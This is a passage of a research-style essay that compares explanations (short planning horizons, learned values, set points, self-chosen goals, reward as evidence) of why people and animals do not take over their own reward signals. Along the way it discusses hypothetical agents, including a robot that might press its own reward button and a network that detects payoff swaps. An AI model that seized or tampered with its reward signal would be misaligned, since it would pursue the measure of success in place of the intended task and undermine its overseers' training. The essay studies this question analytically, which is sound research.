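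Precommitment in this model depends heavily on the most patient evaluators. In one simulation, the agent precommitted with 1,000 evaluators but not with 100, although the two discount curves looked almost identical. The larger group included an evaluator with γ = 0.999, while the highest γ in the smaller group was 0.99. Raising the smaller group's highest γ to 0.999 was enough to make the agent precommit.

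The model also predicts that very impulsive agents can be the most willing to precommit if they get the chance far enough in advance. They are the most likely to take the smaller reward if nothing stops them, so they have the most to gain from removing that option. If the chance comes only shortly before the smaller reward is available, they are less willing to precommit than patient agents.

Experiments on pigeons published in 1972 and 1974 provide some support for the model. Some pigeons that preferred a smaller, earlier reward disabled that option beforehand, and they did so more often when the delay before the choice was longer, as the model predicts. Kurth-Nelson and Redish knew of no tests of their other predictions.

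The evidence from people is less clear. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012), in *Don't Let Me Do That!*, list many everyday examples of precommitment, including gambling machines that make players set a spending limit, but note that researchers had no established way to study it in the laboratory. A later experiment, *Restricting Temptations*, found that people's brain activity during precommitment varied with their self-control. But *Conquering the inner couch potato* casts doubt on the idea that people precommit only because they expect their willpower to fail. In a task with delayed rewards, a simpler model without such failures explained people's choices just as well. People might also precommit to motivate themselves.

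### Resisting a reward they would take

Someone who flushes their cigarettes down the toilet expects to want them later, and gives enough weight to the future to act against that temptation. A single short planning horizon can't explain this behaviour, because an agent that disregarded the later benefits of not smoking would have no reason to throw the cigarettes away.

However, precommitment does not require an aim other than reward. The hyperbolic agent removes the smaller reward because it values the larger one more while both are still far off. Kurth-Nelson and Redish suggest that an animal could learn to precommit from the results of past choices, without consciously expecting to give in. Alternatively, a deliberate system in the brain might foresee what a more impulsive system will do and act to prevent it. Their model is compatible with both explanations, and the pigeon experiments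 do not distinguish between them.

Refusing a drug is also weak evidence against pure reward maximisation, because a far-sighted reward maximiser would refuse any drug that reduced its total reward over time. A better test would offer people a lasting source of reward with no later drawbacks. If they understood the offer and still acted to ensure they could never accept it, they would probably be protecting something they valued more than the reward.

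## Competing explanations of why natural agents are not pure reward maximisers

People who throw away their cigarettes are planning against a reward they expect to want. But short planning horizons could still be the reason why people and animals do not go further and try to control their reward signals directly. Set out as an argument, this explanation has four premises:

1. Animals and people learn from reward.
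2. An agent that learns from reward aims to get as much of it as possible.
3. If such an agent planned far enough ahead, it would try to take over its reward signal.
4. Animals and people rarely try to do this.

If all four premises are true, animals and people do not plan far enough ahead. A rival explanation therefore has to reject one of them, and most reject the second. In support of the third, Aslanides calls a takeover the most rational choice, almost by definition, for an agent that wants to maximise reward. That holds only if a takeover is possible, would raise the agent's long-run reward, and is likely enough to succeed.

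### What a short horizon can explain

In the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a contributor who researched dopamine and human decision-making gives a version of this explanation: "I think humans do optimize for reward, we just do it badly." On this view, people estimate future reward by imagining a few vivid outcomes and roughly averaging them.

The contributor applies this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user a simulated life of the most rewarding experiences possible. Most people say they would refuse it. Suppose someone expects each day in the machine to be worth 2 units more than an ordinary day, and counts their family's grief as a loss of 5,000 units. Over 10,000 days, the net gain from the machine is 15,000 units. But if the person imagines only one day in the machine and the grief, and averages the two, they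 get about −2,500 and refuse. This error in adding up the rewards is a limit on planning, and it can occur even if they care about all 10,000 days equally.

Limited planning is a good explanation for why agents do not attempt slow or complicated takeovers. A rat cannot discover that a wire in its hypothalamus would be rewarding, let alone make one. An agent planning a takeover with 12 stages and four options at each would face about 17 million possible sequences. The same contributor points out that an experience machine also has to keep running, so an agent would need to do a lot of planning before building its own.

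Quick rewards are a problem for the explanation that limited planning horizons keep natural agents from being pure reward maximisers. Drugs provide reward with little planning, and steep discounting makes them more attractive. People who refuse drugs for the sake of their health or their family are looking further ahead.

An intermediate horizon could account for both kinds of behaviour. In the earlier example of a drug whose harm comes 100 days later, a person refuses the drug if their daily γ is above about 0.984. If a takeover would double their daily reward for ever, but only after ten years of unrewarded work, they begin it only if their γ is above about 0.9998. Someone who cares only about reward, and whose γ is between these two values, therefore refuses the drug and never begins the takeover. They would, however, accept a takeover that was quick, harmless and permanent.

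### Learning from reward without aiming at it

Alex Turner rejects the second premise in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. When someone goes out for pizza with friends, the taste triggers reward, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to see my friends". It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person was having them. Someone who often thinks "this will be so rewarding" may come to value reward for its own sake, but most people's thoughts are mainly about pizza and friends.

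Turner applies the same reasoning to a robot whose trainer presses a reward button when it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot may come to understand that if it pressed the button itself, it would be trained to press it again and would then stop collecting rubbish. If it has learned to value collecting rubbish, it leaves the button alone. Turner thinks people likewise usually refuse such rewards because they have learned to care about things like dogs and don't want to become someone who no longer does. Foresight prevents a takeover in this explanation, but would lead people to attempt one in the horizon explanation.

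Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy that earns the most reward. Turner imagines an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. An algorithm called value iteration updates each state's value from the values of neighbouring states, so the drug's value spreads one step further with every round. If the drug is 1,000 steps away and the discount factor γ is 0.999, the agent's location eventually gains about 37 per cent of the drug's value, and the agent may set off. But value iteration starts with a list of the rewards in every state. An agent without such a list would have to try everything, which Turner notes would quickly kill it.

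He concedes that people value pleasure itself to some extent, since he thinks most would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they needed the calories. In 2023, he also added a note limiting the essay to training methods that adjust an agent's behaviour without building a model of its environment. This limits how far the essay applies to people, who do plan with such models, at least for important decisions.

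A second contributor to the online discussion objects that even these training methods can produce an agent that pursues reward, although the methods themselves contain no plan to do so. Suppose researchers train a simple network to choose between two arms, of which only the left one pays. If they stop training and swap the payoffs, the network keeps choosing left. But a network that receives its own reward history as input can learn to detect the swap, and it changes arms after perhaps five wrong choices, with no further training. Turner's conclusion therefore depends on what the agent observes and which situations it trains in. The example does not show that the network would tamper with its reward, since it never had that option.

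*Two notions of a goal* suggests a compromise that distinguishes target states, which an agent tries to bring about, from a success metric, which it uses to judge how valuable states are. For example, eating an ice cream is a target state, and the value conveyed by the resulting reward signal is a success metric. The essay argues that an animal that keeps learning all its life needs a common measure to choose between pursuing its present targets and looking for better ones. Reward can therefore guide which targets people adopt without being one of those targets.

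In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes describes how a brain might plan for things it desires rather than for reward itself. One part of the system plans with a learned model of the world and chooses whatever it most desires. A much simpler process, which he calls a demon, compares those desires with the reward that arrives. If the planner gave an outcome 10 points of desire and the reward is −5, the demon lowers the desirability of whatever the planner was thinking about. The system as a whole tends towards more reward, although the planner is trying to get the things it desires.

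The demon acts only on prediction errors. A child learns that sweets are rewarding and soon predicts the reward accurately. Years later, the child learns that sweets cause certain brain signals. By then there is no prediction error, so the demon attaches no desire to the signals. Rats show the same blocking effect with cocaine. Byrnes expects most people to have a weak drive for reward that competes with their other desires, and almost nobody to care only about reward.

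Byrnes's account works only if the demon's corrections are crude and mostly limited to what the agent has experienced. A good enough demon would make the planner's desires match the total future reward of every plan, including plans it had never tried. The planner would then want a takeover whenever that gave the most reward. Byrnes says a robot might or might not want to seize its own reward button.

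### Goals that an agent can reach

The first premise also needs some explanation, because nothing in nature hands an animal a number after each action. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, propose that animals generate reward internally by comparing their present state with a desired state, or set point. Reward is then the reduction in distance:

reward = distance to the set point before − distance after

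Suppose an animal's set points for food and water are both 10, and it currently has 8 units of food and 4 of water. Its distance from the set points is √(2² + 6²), or 6.32. Drinking 2 units reduces the distance to 4.47, for a reward of 1.85. Eating 2 units reduces it only to 6, for a reward of 0.32, so the animal drinks. Once it has reached both set points, drinking 2 more units gives a reward of −2.

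Under this formula, the rewards over any period add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. An animal whose needs stay within bounds therefore has a long-run reward of zero, whether it lives comfortably or is always hungry. Discounting favours the comfortable life, because the discounted sum is higher the closer the animal stays to its set points and the sooner it reaches them. In this model, the preference for comfort over hunger depends on a limited horizon.

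Juechems and Summerfield extend set points to goals such as financial security or moral worth. In standard theory, a school student choosing a career would have to search an enormous number of possible futures for the most rewarding one. On their account, she decides to become a lawyer and then takes steps towards that goal, such as studying for her exams.

They also cite evidence that taxi drivers tend to stop work once they have earned a fixed amount, even when customers are plentiful. For example, a driver with a target of $200 works four hours on a day that pays $50 an hour and eight hours on a day that pays $25. Working six hours each day would take the same total time and earn $450 instead of $400.

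A more direct experiment does not clearly distinguish keeping quantities balanced from maximising reward. People stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, and earned money according to whichever animal they had fewer of. They tended to choose the scarcer animal, and activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how far each choice reduced the imbalance. But keeping the numbers balanced also earned the most money, so a reward maximiser would have made similar choices.

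Set points explain why endless stimulation might not appeal to an agent, since it gains nothing more once it has nothing left to correct. They do not rule out a takeover, however. If the animal in the example could fix its internal readings at 10 and 10, it would collect 6.3 units of reward at once and then feel satisfied while it starved. Whether it would want to do so depends on whether its goal is to be fed or to have readings that indicate it is fed, and the formula does not specify which.

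Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that animals sometimes eat or drink for pleasure alone, as when they consume saccharin. They also don't know how people acquire goals like becoming a lawyer. They can't say that people choose these goals because they are rewarding, since they define reward by progress towards goals.

### Where the goals might come from

One possible explanation is that natural selection gave animals direct drives for things that help them reproduce. An animal that valued only its number of descendants would have to work out how drinking today affects its chance of having grandchildren. An animal that values water, warmth and sex directly can leave more descendants without understanding why. A simulated bird found more worms when its reward included novelty, which shows how such extra drives can help an agent with limited planning ability.

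Even an animal that could plan perfectly would face the same problem, because it would lack information. Suppose eating a certain fruit raises the share of an animal's young that survive from 50 to 52 per cent. To detect this reliably, the animal would need to compare roughly 10,000 young born to parents that ate the fruit with 10,000 born to parents that did not. No animal sees that many, but selection acts on large numbers of young over many generations, so it can produce a taste for the fruit.

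The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels formalised this argument in 2006. If people correctly understood how their actions affect their number of descendants, evolution would only need to make them want descendants. Because evolution cannot give them that understanding, they leave more descendants if they also value intermediate things such as food.

This argument explains why animals don't aim at reproductive success, but not why they don't maximise the internal reward they inherited. A hungry animal with a taste for fruit could still prefer an electrode that imitates the taste. Selection would work against animals that starved while stimulating themselves only if their ancestors had faced similar temptations, and purified drugs and electrodes are too recent for that.

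People may also get goals from other people. According to a more radical account, people do not work out which actions lead to much later rewards, and most long-term planning is socially learned behaviour. A teenager applies to university because that is what people do at that age, or because it fits the sort of person they want to be. Habits that tended to work have persisted in the culture, so the behaviour resembles far-sighted planning. On this account, someone might refuse a drug because people like them don't take drugs, without calculating its long-term effects.

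The evidence for the social account comes largely from introspection, and the account does not explain what rats do. It also fits poorly with some evidence about addiction. If people made long-term plans only for socially approved reasons, drug users should not plan carefully to get drugs, but *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) cites people who fabricate medical records or go from doctor to doctor until they get a prescription. The account could still accommodate some of these plans, because they may cover only days or weeks and users can learn such methods from each other.

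Gershman proposes that agents choose their own reward functions. In his model, the agent picks a goal state and gets a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 elsewhere. It picks the goal that it expects to produce the most pleasant surprise:

expected surprise = actual value of pursuing the goal − the agent's current estimate of that value

For example, if pursuing the exit of a maze is worth 0.9 and the agent estimates it at 0.4, the expected surprise is 0.5. Once the agent learns the way out, its estimate rises to 0.9 and the surprise falls to zero, so it looks for a new goal. This fits a finding that people often prefer a rising series of payments to a falling one, even if the total is lower. It also fits an experiment in which children took pencils attached to a wall. Children told to fetch a pencil mostly took one within easy reach, while those told to play a game preferred the ones they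 had to jump for.

An agent that can choose its own reward function could decide that everything is rewarding. Gershman argues that this would gain it nothing, because it would soon predict the reward and no longer be surprised by it. He also considers agents that give some weight to value itself, and for them accurate prediction removes only part of the incentive. Suppose an agent gives 10 per cent of its weight to value and 90 per cent to surprise. Once it can predict the results accurately, surprise falls to zero, so taking over its reward function, worth 100, scores 10 and an ordinary life, worth 50, scores 5. The agent still prefers the takeover. A drug that directly raised the prediction error, as in Redish's model of addiction, could also remain attractive however often the agent took it.

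Gershman acknowledges that he has not yet fully worked out the proposal as a practical algorithm. Researchers also do not know whether it can predict which goals people choose.

### Reward as evidence

In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) objects that all goal-based explanations must account for how people learn their goals. This is a problem because learning usually means getting better at something, and a goal is supposed to specify what that is. He also rejects the view that people aim at innate reward signals, because it would make love and science mere means of triggering those signals.

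He proposes that a reward signal is evidence about a hidden quantity he calls basic value. He compares this to vision, where the brain uses a signal from the retina to judge how far away an object is, but the judgement is about the object, not the signal. Similarly, the pleasure of eating is evidence that eating is good, and the mind is trying to obtain whatever is good.

Suppose an agent thinks an activity is equally likely to be good or bad. A reward signal follows 80 per cent of good activities and 20 per cent of bad ones. If the signal arrives, the agent should raise its probability that the activity is good from 50 to 80 per cent. But if the agent knows that pressing a button always produces the signal, whether the activity is good or bad, the probability stays at 50 per cent when the button is pressed. The agent therefore has no reason to press it, just as people do not try to bring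 an object closer by creating an optical illusion.

This makes people and animals resemble Dewey's value learners, or the agent that Everitt and Hutter designed to learn a utility function from its rewards. De Font-Reaulx adds that an agent doesn't need to reason about probabilities to learn this way. An ordinary learning rule reaches the correct values in simple settings if the signal is right on average. The rule fails if the signal is systematically wrong. For example, an animal whose basic value is healthy eating, but whose signal responds to sugar, learns to overvalue sugar. A person can correct this by reasoning, and might want a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

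Addiction is harder to explain on this view, because many people know that a drug produces a misleading signal and still want it. De Font-Reaulx could answer that wanting may be like an optical illusion, which people still see even when they know it is one. People would then be imperfect value learners, and the account would predict that they resist false rewards only where reasoning controls what they do.

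De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as the quantity that regulates motivation, and leaves open whether anything in the world corresponds to it. If nothing does, it is unclear what makes a signal misleading, or in what sense a person who prefers the button has made a mistake.

### What each account predicts

These accounts agree about much of what people and animals ordinarily do. They differ more clearly about what would happen if foresight or the available rewards changed:

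| Account | Foresight lengthens | A takeover becomes quick, safe and lasting | The agent knows of a reward it has never experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | Attempts more slow takeovers and fewer quick, harmful ones | Accepts it | Pursues it if it expects enough reward |
| Learned values (Turner, Byrnes) | Protects its present values better | Usually declines | Usually feels little desire for it |
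| Set points | Finds better routes to its goals | Accepts it only if its goal is the reading itself | Wants it if it would meet a need or goal |
| Self-chosen goals (Gershman) | Foresees that the surprise will fade | May try it, then loses interest | Wants it if it expects a pleasant surprise |
| Reward as evidence | Recognises more false signals | Declines if it knows the signal is false | Wants it if it has other evidence that it is good |
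| Social learning | Changes little unless social roles change | Does what its group approves of | Depends on what others say about it |

The evolutionary argument has no row in the table because it concerns which rewards animals inherit. If it is correct, a species with better foresight and information would need fewer intermediate drives, but only after many generations of selection.

The horizon explanation and Turner's both predict that better foresight will make people refuse harmful drugs, so such refusals can't show which explanation is right. The two differ on takeovers that would increase a person's long-run reward but leave them caring about nothing else. The contributor who thinks people pursue reward badly expects more rational people to pursue it more accurately. A reply in the same discussion says any such effect must be weak, since many very capable people do the opposite, but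 neither offers measurements.

A quick, safe and lasting takeover would be a better test, but so far researchers can only ask about imaginary ones, such as the experience machine. People who refuse the machine may doubt that it would keep working, or worry about their families. Researchers could remove these objections one at a time, for example by adding that the machine never fails and that everyone the person loves will be happy. Most people should eventually accept if they refuse because of such worries, but many should still refuse if they value real friendships or achievements for their own sake.

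Researchers could test how people respond to a reward they have never experienced by describing a new, harmless source of pleasure to two groups and letting only one try it. If people simply pursue expected reward, trying it should matter only because it changes how much pleasure they expect. If desires come mainly from experience, people who have tried it should want it more than others who expect just as much pleasure. Byrnes's account allows for exceptions where evolution has already linked a need to a likely result. When an animal is short of salt, for instance, its brain can immediately increase the appeal of a plan to eat something salty, without trial and error.

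Several of these explanations can be true at once. Evolution could supply basic needs and their set points, learning could attach desires to the things that meet those needs, and other people could suggest more distant goals. Short horizons could then keep people from discovering takeovers that their learned values would lead them to refuse anyway.

Other combinations of these explanations conflict. An agent with fixed set points stops once it reaches them and acts again only when its state drifts away, whereas the agent in Gershman's model immediately looks for something new. His model is a better fit for someone who climbs a mountain and then plans a harder climb, but set points better describe someone who has eaten enough, so the two explanations may apply to different activities.

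The horizon explanation and de Font-Reaulx's cannot both be right about the same decision, because under the first the person wants the reward signal, and under the second they want what it indicates. But each could be right about different decisions by the same person, who might take a drug for the feeling and refuse the experience machine because its friendships would not be real.
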